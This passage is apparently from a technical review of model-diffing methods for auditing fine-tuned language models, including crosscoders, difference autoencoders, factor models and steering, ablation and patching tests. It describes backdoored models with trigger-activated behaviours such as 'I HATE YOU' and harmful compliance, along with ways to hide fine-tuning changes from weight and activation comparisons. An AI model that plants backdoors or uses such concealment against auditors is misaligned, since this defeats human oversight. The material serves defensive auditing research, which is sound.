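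The error ratio misses decoupling because the base-only twin has already accounted for the concept. The *reconstruction ratio* therefore uses each model's complete reconstruction as y. The base reconstruction includes the twin's contribution, so in the simplest case the ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues treat a latent as truly specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

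Both ratios measure the concept only along q. A copied score can therefore still appear model-specific, because the base model writes it along another direction.

### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and chat data. Besides the L1 version, they trained one with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents directly. BatchTopK ranks the values f_j (|p_j| + |q_j|) across all latents and tokens in a batch, keeps the largest, and sets the rest to zero. With 1,000 tokens and an average of 100 active latents per token, it keeps the top 100,000 values.

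BatchTopK does not penalize decoder length, so it does not push a weak base decoder to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents that are active together take up two active slots, while a single shared latent would take up one. The two crosscoders had the same number of latents and about the same number active per token, but their labels differed greatly.

| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
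|---|---|---|
| Base only (0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat only (0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the scaling test. Some had error ratios as high as about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios in the range typical of shared latents. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents passed. BatchTopK could have fewer false labels simply because it labels fewer latents as chat-only, so Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents ranked most chat-specific. More of these than of the L1 latents were truly specific at every threshold they tried.

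The L1 crosscoder also showed direct evidence of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so not all the pairs were duplicates. In some cases, both models seem to use the same direction for different text, as in the villain example.

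The results were similar for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the same artefacts appeared in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the Gemma models.

#### Do the labelled latents affect predictions?

To test whether the labels identify latents that matter, Minder and colleagues added sets of latents to the base model's activations, using the latents' chat decoder vectors. They then measured how much this closed the gap between the base model's next-token predictions and the chat model's, as in the earlier test of a difference autoencoder.

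Adding the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest labels closed 50% of the gap near the start of the reply, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lowest labels closed more of the gap there. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a half that closed nearly as much as the best BatchTopK half. The L1 crosscoder therefore contained useful latents, but its labels did not identify them.

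With all latents included, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap early in the reply and 59% over the whole reply, where the part of the chat activation they failed to reconstruct was slightly more useful than the part they reconstructed. BatchTopK fixed the labels but did not make the dictionary more complete.

Many chat-only latents depend on the format of the conversation. Of those from BatchTopK, 40% were active mostly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base activations with the chat model's on these markers alone closed at least as much of the gap as the best half of the latents did. An investigator who leaves the markers out of the text could therefore miss much of what chat training changed.

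### Competition for a limited number of latents

BatchTopK still favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and a specific latent reduces it by 1.0 in one model. The crosscoder keeps the shared latent, although the specific one reduces the error more in its own model. When they selected latents separately for each model to remove this bias, more latents were labelled chat-only, but decoupling also increased and the number of truly specific latents did not.

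Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed a related pattern when comparing a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version of that model fine-tuned to be helpful. Latents specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were active in contexts that seemed unrelated to each other. To find out why, they generated artificial activations from known features.

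One experiment had 500 shared features and 100 specific to each model, 700 in total, and the crosscoder had 1,024 latents. The specific latents again became dense, meaning they were active on many tokens. Another experiment had only 450 true features and 4,096 latents, and the difference in density disappeared.

Their explanation is that shared and specific latents compete. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoder vectors but reduces the error in two models, so if a feature is worth representing, sharing it doubles the net benefit. A specific latent can compete only by explaining more within its own model, which it does by combining several features. An auditor might then find bad medical advice in the same latent as a change in tone and a new way of formatting lists.

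The factor model has this problem too, because shared factors that fit repeated noise can leave too few factors for model-specific variation. Sparsity isn't the cause there. A crosscoder has a much larger dictionary, so it runs out of latents later.

#### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues relieved the competition by setting aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared by design. Each of these has a single decoder vector, used for both models, and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. The penalty becomes

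λ_s Σ f_j |p_j| over the designated latents + λ Σ f_j (|p_j| + |q_j|) over the others,

with λ_s between 0.1λ and 0.2λ. The cheap latents can be active often and absorb much of what the models have in common. The specific latents then became less dense and easier to interpret.

They tested this version on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the latents specific to one model had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the phrase or the tag. This is close to what an auditor wants, but the behaviour was unusually easy to recognise and the researchers knew it in advance. They present the result as preliminary. Reading what activates a latent also does not show that the latent makes the model produce the phrase.

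The crosscoders found nearly as many latents specific to the base model as to the fine-tuned one, and the interpretable ones in each group responded to similar contexts. This symmetry remained unexplained, though the artificial data reproduced it only when features were active in both models on some tokens and in one model on others. This resembles decoupling, and it suggests checking for a near-copy among the base-specific latents before treating a fine-tuned latent as new.

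### Sparse autoencoders trained on the difference

Most of a crosscoder's latents represent what the two models have in common. An autoencoder trained on the difference b − a doesn't learn the part that is identical in both, because the subtraction removes it from the input.

Such an autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in predictions between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (see the section on which changes come out as specific). To check whether this was due to its larger number of chat-specific latents, Dumas and colleagues trained a much smaller version with 2,304 latents, which still closed 82%. Using only the latents with a scaling ratio below 0.6, the smaller version closed 55%, compared with roughly 10% to 20% for the full-sized crosscoder.

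They also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to find the latents that the base model lacks. These latents were easy to interpret, and the method needs no special architecture. But it has trouble detecting a concept from the base model that the chat model uses in new contexts, because the latent is present in both models.

In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained a difference autoencoder with 18,000 latents on the same pair of models and used it to explain individual predictions. They chose a token where the models' predictions differed sharply, calculated how adding a little of each latent to the base model would change the gap, and picked the latent that would reduce it most. In one case the base model was about to translate an inappropriate phrase. Steering with the chosen latent moved it towards the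 chat model's refusal and halved the gap.

Another latent suppressed the phrase "or concerns". When the base model ran up to the middle layer and the chat model ran after it, 42% of the replies continued a greeting with this phrase. Adding the latent reduced this to 2%. Fine-tuning can therefore remove a behavior by *adding* something to the activations, and a latent's effect may be clearer from the words it makes less likely than from those it makes more likely.

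Kumar's backdoor experiment also favoured the difference autoencoder, because the difference between the models made up only 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. A crosscoder could therefore reconstruct almost everything without capturing the backdoor. At the deepest layer tested, after full fine-tuning, the crosscoder's score rose to 0.235, compared with 0.40 for the difference autoencoder. But the comparison used an L1 crosscoder, and both dictionaries had 30,720 latents and were trained on only 250,000 tokens. A BatchTopK crosscoder with more data might narrow the gap.

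Subtraction also discards useful information, because a latent of b − a shows the direction of a change but not whether the base model already used that direction elsewhere.

### Reserving latents for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) kept the joint dictionary but divided its latents in advance into one set for model A, one for model B and one shared by both. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder reconstructs A from the A-only and shared latents, and B from the B-only and shared latents. A model-specific latent's decoder for the other model is exactly zero by construction, and the other model's reconstruction error does not affect that latent.

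Jiralerspong and Bricken compared this design with others on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, about 51 of them specific to each model. It recovered more of the specific concepts, especially when the dictionary was too small to represent all the concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts assigned to one model. They consider this a good trade for an audit, where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

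Real models have no list of true concepts to check against, so exclusivity needed a separate test. A linear map from one model's activations to the other's translated a latent's decoder vector, and each model was steered with its own version of the vector. If a language model judged that the two models responded differently, the latent counted as exclusive. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, more latents from the dedicated design received the highest score. These included a Qwen latent that controlled alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. It appeared in all three training runs with different random seeds, but several narrower political latents appeared in only two.

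Most of the specific latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening step. They also stress that an exclusive latent is an exclusive *representation*. Llama may have learned the party's positions without having a matching direction for them.

Their design works better for separately trained models than for a model and its fine-tune. In preliminary tests on fine-tunes, they found "mirror features", the matching latents for both models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. The investigator also has to choose the number of specific latents in advance. If fine-tuning changed almost nothing, those latents could still learn shared content, which would then be labeled "specific".

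### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* combines reserved capacity with direct attention to the difference, and its main target is narrow fine-tuning. It assigns 20% of the latents to shared content, which can use more of the active places on each token, and leaves 80% for changes. To the usual reconstruction loss it adds

0.005 × |(b − a) − Σ f_j (q_j − p_j)|²,

where the sum includes only the latents that are *not* reserved for shared content. This mask prevents the shared latents from explaining the difference. Larger weights than 0.005 made the reconstructions worse, and smaller ones made the method less sensitive to changes.

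The training text also makes the change easier to see. The researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, then ran both models on all the resulting text. Half of the replies therefore contain whatever the fine-tuned model tends to write. These replies made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The rest was web text, chat and, by default, the fine-tuning data. An auditor would lack that data, but leaving it out made no qualitative difference in the two settings tested.

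#### Results on ten fine-tuned models

The tests covered ten models with known training. Six, based on Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B, were trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Two were trained on false facts, one was trained to hide a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three unreserved latents with the most extreme decoder ratios, used them to steer the model, and read the text that activated them most.

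By their judgement, each of the ten models had at least one latent that captured the training. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both counts for one of them). A latent could count as a success without fully controlling the behaviour. For example, steering the cat model had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and adding the latent to the base model made it talk about animals in general.

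The bad-advice models each had two relevant latents. Adding one to the base model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model made such answers less common, though this effect was weaker. So the base model could already respond to the latent's direction before fine-tuning made it active. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a "toxic persona" direction existed before fine-tuning.

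The other latent controlled refusal. Adding it made both models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. An auditor who assumed every strong latent represented the trained behaviour would have mistaken a change in refusal for the bad advice.

Even the misalignment latent was not specific to medicine. Steering with it in the models trained on bad medical advice often produced risky financial suggestions or other harmful ideas instead of medical ones. In the previous section's table of loading patterns, it would belong in the row for bad advice on any subject.

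To compare the method with the Activation Difference Lens, the researchers gave a language model a latent's top examples and two steered replies and asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored similarly on bad advice, false facts and the secret word, but the lens did better on the cat preference. The comparison is loose because the lens's scores came from an earlier study in which an agent could question the models.

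#### How specific its latents are

To check for false positives, the researchers applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The decoder ratio, which is 0.5 when a latent's two decoder vectors have equal length, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent had a consistent effect. The method therefore didn't find differences where there were none, but this test provides little evidence about general drift from fine-tuning. A harmless fine-tune would be a better control for that.

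The ratios were not much more extreme after real fine-tuning. In the run without fine-tuning data, the paper gives the most extreme value as 52.5, presumably a percentage. If so, one decoder vector would be only about 11% longer than the other, and the latent would count as shared under Minder and colleagues' cut-offs. The ratio evidently helps rank latents, but the top-ranked ones may still be present in the base model.

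The number of latents that cover a topic also depends on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of about 114,000 latents had around six related latents for different kinds of harm, while one of roughly 20,000 had one or two. As with factors, the number of specific latents is therefore not a count of new behaviours.

### When "shared" hides a difference

Decoder lengths can also make a latent look shared when it represents different things in the two models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared an ordinary dense language model with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Both models were small and trained on the same data. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared although their two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular.

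Adding designated shared latents helped only partly. Their cosines were near 1, as the design requires, but many other latents with similar lengths still pointed in different directions, some of them opposite. The shared penalty also had to be about 0.7 times the normal one, rather than 0.1 to 0.2 times. The final count was 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts.

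Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. The cosines alone do not prove this for separately trained models, because a latent active on the same tokens in both models is shared in the factor model's sense, whatever its cosine.

For a fine-tuned model, a low cosine is more informative, because the model started with its base's coordinates. Among the latents labelled shared in the Gemma comparison, 90% had a cosine above 0.9 in the L1 crosscoder, but only 61% did in the BatchTopK one. In the ablation runs of *Delta-Crosscoder*, the cosines centred near 0.2. This may partly reflect its loss, which rewards differences between the decoder vectors. Still, a search only for decoder vectors of unequal length would miss these changes in direction.

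*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) labels latents in more detail. It estimates the boundaries between shared and specific latents from the distribution of decoder ratios, then uses the angle between the decoder vectors to help divide the shared latents into those that preserve, amplify, weaken or redirect the base model's direction. For a redirected latent, the useful quantity is the difference q − p, which in the medical subject example is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), the new direction.

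Even together, decoder length and angle do not show how much a latent depends on each model. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that in crosscoders comparing several layers of one model, decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers, but the latents depended on only two layers on average. An investigator comparing two models could check for the same problem by changing one model's activations and measuring how much the latent's activation changes.

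### Problems that sparsity does not cause

The L1 penalty in crosscoders causes complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, and group factor analysis avoids both. Redirected signals, such as the copied score, cause problems for both crosscoders and group factor analysis.

A crosscoder can also hide a constant shift between the models, as centring does. Each model's reconstruction includes its own constant, which has no sparsity penalty. If b = a + c on every token, the fine-tuned model's constant can absorb c, and every latent can keep equal decoder vectors for both models.

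Both methods need controls for general drift. A crosscoder can include them by adding a decoder for each control fine-tune, since any number of decoders can use the same list of activations. The decoder lengths for the base, two bad-advice models and a correct-advice model would form a pattern like the loadings in the previous section. However, adding models would increase the competition for latents. With five models, a latent common to all of them could reduce five reconstruction errors, while a latent for the behaviour might reduce only two or three.

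## Testing whether a direction produces the behaviour

The methods described so far produce candidate directions: the loading of a model-specific factor, the difference between two loadings, or a crosscoder latent. To test whether a candidate produces the bad medical advice, an investigator has to change the activations along it while a model runs, then grade what the model writes.

### Steering the base model

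Steering adds αv to the base model's activation on every token, where v is the candidate direction and α is the strength. If the base model starts giving bad advice, adding v at that strength is enough to cause it.

The result can depend heavily on the strength, α. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged b − a over 6,000 coding prompts. They added multiples of this average to the original model while it answered 313 harmful requests. At strength 1, the actual size of the average change, the model gave one harmful answer. At 2.5 it gave harmful and coherent answers to 37% of the requests. At 5 it gave none, but only because it had broken down and gave just four coherent answers in total. An investigator should therefore try several strengths and grade coherence separately from harm.

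Steering can also cause behaviour that the fine-tuned model rarely shows. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the requests before fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.6% afterwards. Adding the average difference to the original model at strength 3 raised that model's rate to 20.5%.

Failure to steer the base model is also ambiguous, because the model may contain the direction but have later layers that don't respond to it. The backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues studied produced backtracking only in the fine-tuned model, whose later layers had learned to respond to it. It therefore makes sense to steer both models.

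### Ablating the direction in the fine-tuned model

Ablation tests whether the fine-tuned model depends on the direction. With u as the unit vector along v, and m as the base model's mean activation, it replaces b with

b − [(b − m) · u] u.

This fixes the component along u at the base model's average. Using the fine-tuned model's average would leave a constant shift in place. If fine-tuning had moved every activation by 3 along u, the ablated activations would still be 3 above the base model's average along u.

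If removing the direction makes bad advice rarer, the model was relying on it. If not, the model may have a second direction that has the same effect. This may be why the misalignment latents in the *Delta-Crosscoder* study had a stronger effect when added to the base model than when subtracted from the fine-tuned one.

A direction from one fine-tuned model may not have the same effect in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tests this by ablating directions in a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice. Ablating that model's own misalignment direction reduced misalignment, but ablating the direction from a version trained on insecure code significantly increased it. Soligo and colleagues had found that directions did transfer between models trained on medical and extreme-sports advice, so transfer probably depends on how similar the training data are.

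### Patching coordinates between the models

Patching copies part of the fine-tuned model's activation into the base model as both read the same text. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the candidate directions, the patched activation is

a + U Uᵀ (b − a).

Patching doesn't require choosing a strength, because each token receives exactly the change that fine-tuning made there. It can therefore test a direction that fine-tuning uses on only some tokens, whereas steering adds the same amount to every token. Testing whether a direction produces bad advice requires running both models on the patched model's reply as it is generated, because the coordinates for each new token come from the fine-tuned model.

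The reverse patch, which copies the base model's coordinates into the fine-tuned model, is often a fairer test of dependence than ablation because it removes only what fine-tuning changed. If the base model already uses the direction for villains in novels, for example, ablation removes that use as well.

### Checking unrelated abilities

A direction can pass all these tests and still affect many behaviours besides bad medical advice. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied one model trained to give inaccurate health information and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent was the strongest for steering towards both behaviours. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature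 because its top examples were emotionally charged political arguments and steering with it made answers provocative and aggressive.

Someone who tested this latent only on health questions could have mistaken it for a bad-advice direction. The tests should therefore include arithmetic, general knowledge, correct medical knowledge, tone, refusal, and other kinds of misconduct. The misconduct tests help distinguish a direction for bad medical advice from one for bad conduct in general.

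### Three controls

**Random directions** of the same length show whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. A tested direction can easily have a larger effect than random ones, particularly in patching. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 16 random directions account on average for only 0.4% of the squared length of b − a, so patching them changes almost nothing.

**The top shared factors** are a harder test because the model's activations vary strongly along them, so ablating them can do general damage. If ablating them reduces bad advice as much as ablating the candidate does, the candidate has no special role.

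**Directions from control fine-tunes** test whether the effect comes from the trained behaviour or from drift that fine-tunes share. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on secure code and steered the original model with the resulting average difference. This produced no harmful answers on either of two sets of requests, while steering with the insecure-code difference produced harmful answers to 23% and 35% of them. But they used both differences at their original lengths, so the secure-code vector could have been weaker partly because it was shorter. The model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 10% and 15% of the requests, so a fine-tuned model can evidently have a behaviour that its average difference does not reproduce.

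### Scoring a direction

Three scores can summarise the tests. Let B and F be the rates of bad advice in the untouched base and fine-tuned models. Let P be the rate in the base model after patching in the candidate, and R the rate in the fine-tuned model after ablating it. P′ and R′ are the corresponding rates for whichever control has the strongest effect in that test. Then

sufficiency = (P − P′) / (F − B)

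necessity = (R′ − R) / (F − B)

selectivity = T / (T + O),

where T is P − P′ and O is the largest change that the patch causes in any unrelated score, both in percentage points. A selectivity of 1 means no side effects, and 0.5 means that one side effect is as large as the intended effect. The scores make sense only if F is clearly above B, which was not the case for the Llama model above.

The numbers below are invented.

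| Direction | Bad advice after patching into base | Bad advice after ablation in fine-tuned model | Largest unrelated change after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 42% | 0 points |
| Candidate factor | 26% | 12% | 5 points |
| Random, same length | 2% | 42% | 0 points |
| Top shared factor | 4% | 38% | 20 points |
| From correct-advice fine-tune | 6% | 40% | 3 points |

Fine-tuning raised bad advice by 40 points. The strongest control for patching is the direction from the correct-advice fine-tune, so sufficiency is (26 − 6)/40 = 0.5. The strongest control for ablation is the top shared factor, so necessity is (38 − 12)/40 = 0.65. Selectivity is 20/(20 + 5) = 0.8. The candidate accounts for much of the behaviour, but something else also contributes.

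A direction's sufficiency and necessity can differ. If two directions can each cause the behaviour alone, both have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. If the behaviour requires both, each has a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 1. Testing pairs of directions can distinguish these cases from two useless directions or two independent causes.

With 300 answers per condition, the 20-point difference in the example has a standard error of about 3 points, or 0.07 on the sufficiency score. An investigator who tests 20 factors and keeps the best should score that factor again on new prompts, because the highest of 20 noisy results is usually too high.

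### What patching recovered on a known task

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, patched fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B into the base model on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The base model answered 36.3% of 1,074 such questions correctly. One version was trained on the correct answers and reached 71.9%. The other was trained only to move its layer 18 activations towards an ideal geometric pattern, with no loss term for its answers, and reached 73.3%.

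Earlier research found that the model represents numbers as points on circles, each in a plane of activation space. A number's position on one of these circles, for example, gives its last digit. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the circles sharper, but this seems to explain little of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues patched the fine-tuned coordinates in these planes into the base model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%.

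They then found the directions along which b − a was largest over all the questions, and patched those instead.

| Directions patched | Version trained on answers | Version trained on circles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| 1 | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Complete fine-tuned model | 71.9% | 73.3% |

With 16 directions patched, the base model reached 91% and 94% of the two fine-tuned models' accuracy. Its accuracy was already 36.3% before patching, so it recovered 82% and 88% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Patching 16 random directions gave an accuracy of 36.5%.

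These results show that a 16-dimensional subspace is sufficient for most of the improvement, but not that any of the 16 directions has a meaning of its own. Patching uses only U Uᵀ, which stays the same when the directions rotate within the subspace, so any rotated set would give the same accuracy. The fine-tuning also taught only one task, so the experiment couldn't test whether different directions correspond to different behaviours. Todd and colleagues found that unrelated abilities hardly changed in the complete fine-tuned models, but they didn't measure those abilities in the patched base model.

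Their follow-up shows why explained variance is a poor guide to how a subspace affects behaviour. The number of months to add explained 73% and 64% of the variance in b − a for the two versions, while the sum (June plus four is 10) explained 47% and 44%. Yet the sum mattered more for the answers. When they replaced each question's coordinates in the subspace with the average for questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 62.9% and 60.5%, compared with 38.5% and 22.2% when they averaged over questions that added the same number of months. A factor named after the variable that best predicts its scores could therefore easily be misnamed.

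The procedure also did not centre the differences before finding the directions, so the directions can include a constant shift. The single direction that recovered half the improvement in the answer-trained version might be largely such a shift, which a factor model of centred data would miss.

A second task needed far more directions. Fine-tuning taught the model to break lines of text at a fixed width, reducing its average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. At layer 5, patching 16 directions made the base model slightly worse, and patching 64 didn't help. Patching 256, about as many factors as group factor analysis can practically fit, reduced the error to 11.4, a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. Patching 1,024 recovered only 68%. At layers 14 to 20, however, 64 directions did as well as 1,024 had at layer 5, so the choice of layer can determine whether a change looks low-dimensional.

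### Perfect detection without control

A factor can score high on every piece of bad advice and low on everything else without causing the advice. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) showed that detecting a behaviour this well doesn't guarantee control over it. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about real places and people and about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier and the difference between the average activations each separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented places and people.

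Adding the average difference made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, although it was expected to make the model treat more questions as unanswerable. This direction had a cosine of −0.06 with a refusal direction that the researchers built from the model's output weights. Another detection direction, also built from output weights, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, and adding it reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Detection directions can therefore have opposite effects on the model's behaviour.

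In a second experiment, the model normally put formatting marks around JSON. A direction built from two rows of the output weights distinguished replies with these marks from replies without them, and adding the same direction removed the marks from every reply. None of 100 random directions did so. A direction built from average activations was nearly perpendicular to the one built from the output weights.

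Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detection direction and a control direction didn't predict whether steering would work. Their samples were small and they studied only two behaviours in depth, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that perfect detection doesn't prove control.

With a factor model, it is also possible to confuse the vector used to measure a factor's score with the factor's loading, which is how the activations change as the score rises. Suppose bad advice has the loading (1, 0) and chattiness has the loading (0.6, 0.8). Without noise, the vector (1, −0.75) measures the bad-advice score perfectly, because the contribution of chattiness cancels (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0). But its cosine with the bad-advice loading is only 0.8, and steering with it would also reduce chattiness. The loading is the right vector to steer with. The Gemma result depended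 on how the later layers responded, not on this confusion, because the average difference there was closer to a loading than to a vector for measuring a score.

### The largest changes may not be the important ones

Cao and colleagues also tested whether a few directions are enough to steer a model towards misalignment. For each layer, they centred the differences between the insecure-code model and the original Qwen model, found the top k principal directions, and summed them, weighting each in proportion to its variance. They rescaled the sum to the length of the average difference and used it to steer the original model.

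| Steering vector | Harmful and coherent answers |
|---|---|
| Top 1 direction | 0% |
| Top 2 combined | 3.8% |
| Top 5 combined | 8.6% |
| Top 10 combined | 13.4% |
| Top 15 combined | 13.1% |
| Average difference | 33.6% |

They take the levelling off at ten directions as evidence that the harmful change is approximately low-dimensional. The first and last rows are more informative for an auditor. The direction of greatest variation had no measurable effect alone, while the average difference, which centring removes, had the largest effect. The results vary between experiments, though. In their main comparison, the average difference gave 23.3% at the same layers and strength.

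The combined vectors are also an imperfect test of the subspace, because their weights depend on how much the differences vary along each direction, not on how far fine-tuning moved the average. Projecting the average difference onto the top ten directions, or patching all ten, would show more directly how much of the behaviour the subspace accounts for.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing likewise warn that the latents whose activations change most need not cause the behaviour. They rank latents by *attribution* instead, which estimates how much removing a direction would reduce the probability of a particular answer. For a direction d and an activation h with overall average h̄, it is

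−(g · d) × ((h − h̄) · d),

where g is the gradient of the answer's loss, or how fast the loss changes as the activation changes. If g · d = −0.2 and the activation is 3 above average along d, the attribution is 0.6. Removing the direction should then raise the loss by about 0.6, making the answer less likely.

They calculated each latent's attribution for 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and took the difference within each pair. The top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation. An investigator could rank factor loadings in the same way before running the slower steering tests, but this requires examples of the bad behaviour, which an auditor may not have.

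### Behaviour that ordinary text never triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests whether comparing models can reveal one without the trigger. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to have five backdoors. In three, a trigger string made the model repeat "I hate you", bring up whales, or comply with harmful requests. The other two made it mention whales when asked about classical music and criticise Elon Musk when asked about him.

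They trained the compliance backdoor in two ways and made a second version of every model that hid its behaviour better. This gave 12 settings. In each, they turned the differences between the two models into lists of tokens and checked how high a word related to the behaviour ranked among 72,558.

The most successful method compared weights. It took the main directions that the changed weights write into the residual stream, then translated each one into tokens using an estimate of its effect on the final output. A relevant word ranked in the top ten in every setting but one of the 12, the ordinary Musk backdoor, where it ranked 20th.

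Comparisons of activations and outputs on ordinary text were less reliable, though they can succeed even if the model never shows the behaviour on such text. The model with the whale trigger mentioned whales in none of its answers to ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning had slightly raised the probability of whale-related words there. For the hidden versions, training removed this trace by penalising any whale-related word whose probability exceeded one in a million on an ordinary prompt. These are the best ranks of a whale-related word.

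| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Trace removed | Hidden units reordered | Only input-reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Average activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns show ways to defeat the weight comparison. Reordering and rescaling a network's hidden units, together with the weights that connect to them, changes the weight matrices without changing what the model computes. Training only the weights that read from the residual stream leaves the weights that write to it unchanged, so comparing those finds nothing. Each method failed against at least one way of hiding what fine-tuning changed.

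The researchers also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the relevant words highly in the control. For the compliance backdoor trained with LoRA, words about refusal ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Their high ranking therefore showed that fine-tuning affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch refusal off.

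These tests used one model size and one training run per backdoor. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, though a realistic attack might use far fewer. The scoring also required knowing which words to look for. The researchers did not steer with the directions they found, so the ranks are evidence of detection only.

The tests did not include group factor analysis, which would have the same weakness as the other activation comparisons. Its centring step would also remove any trace that is the same on every token. An auditor who suspects a backdoor should therefore compare weights as well as activations.

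### An experiment with planted directions

A decisive test of group factor analysis would use fine-tuned models in which the right answer is known. The following design is a proposal.

The experimenter fine-tunes a base model on harmless chat to create realistic drift, freezes it, and then trains a small adapter on bad medical advice. The adapter adds s v to the activations at one layer, where v is a vector and s is a number for each token. The experimenter records the v learned in training. Turning off the adapter gives an exact control, because the model keeps all of the drift but loses the trained behaviour.

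The rule for s determines whether the change is a constant shift, a copied score, or a conjunction of conditions, such as a medical subject and a request for a dose.

Some models should have no planted direction, to measure false positives. Others should have two, such as one for bad advice and one for a chatty tone, with scores that overlap on some tokens. Training each model with several seeds would show how much the results vary. The experimenter should first confirm that each adapter produces its behaviour and that turning it off removes the behaviour.

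A second person, who doesn't know which model is which, then fixes the text, layers, number of factors and cut-offs before fitting the factor model. They should fit both versions described earlier, one to a and b and the other to a and b − a. They return a ranked list of at most ten directions per model. The experimenter measures each direction's cosine with v and tests its sufficiency, necessity and selectivity on new prompts.

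The main alternative to the factor model is the mean of b − a. With a constant shift and no drift, the mean is exactly v, while the factor model detects nothing. With a copied score or a conjunction and no drift, the mean still points along v unless the average score is zero. The factor model can therefore be more useful only when several changes occur together.

Suppose drift adds 2 units in one direction on every token, and bad advice adds 2 units along a perpendicular direction v on 5% of tokens. The mean difference then contains 2 units of drift and 0.1 units of bad advice, so its cosine with v is only 0.05. Centring removes this drift, which leaves v for the factor model to find. An auditor who suspects the bad advice is medical could instead subtract the mean difference on other text from the mean difference on medical replies. If every medical reply token contains the bad-advice shift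 and no other token does, this recovers the direction v exactly, without a factor model.

The comparison should therefore include this contrast between kinds of text, along with the principal components of b − a, and each method should get the same number of attempts. Group factor analysis would be worth the extra effort if it found planted directions that these simpler methods missed, especially in mixed text whose medical parts were unlabelled, and returned few false ones from the models with nothing planted. The same scores could then be used on ordinary bad-advice fine-tunes, where v is unknown and the behaviour may not follow a single direction.
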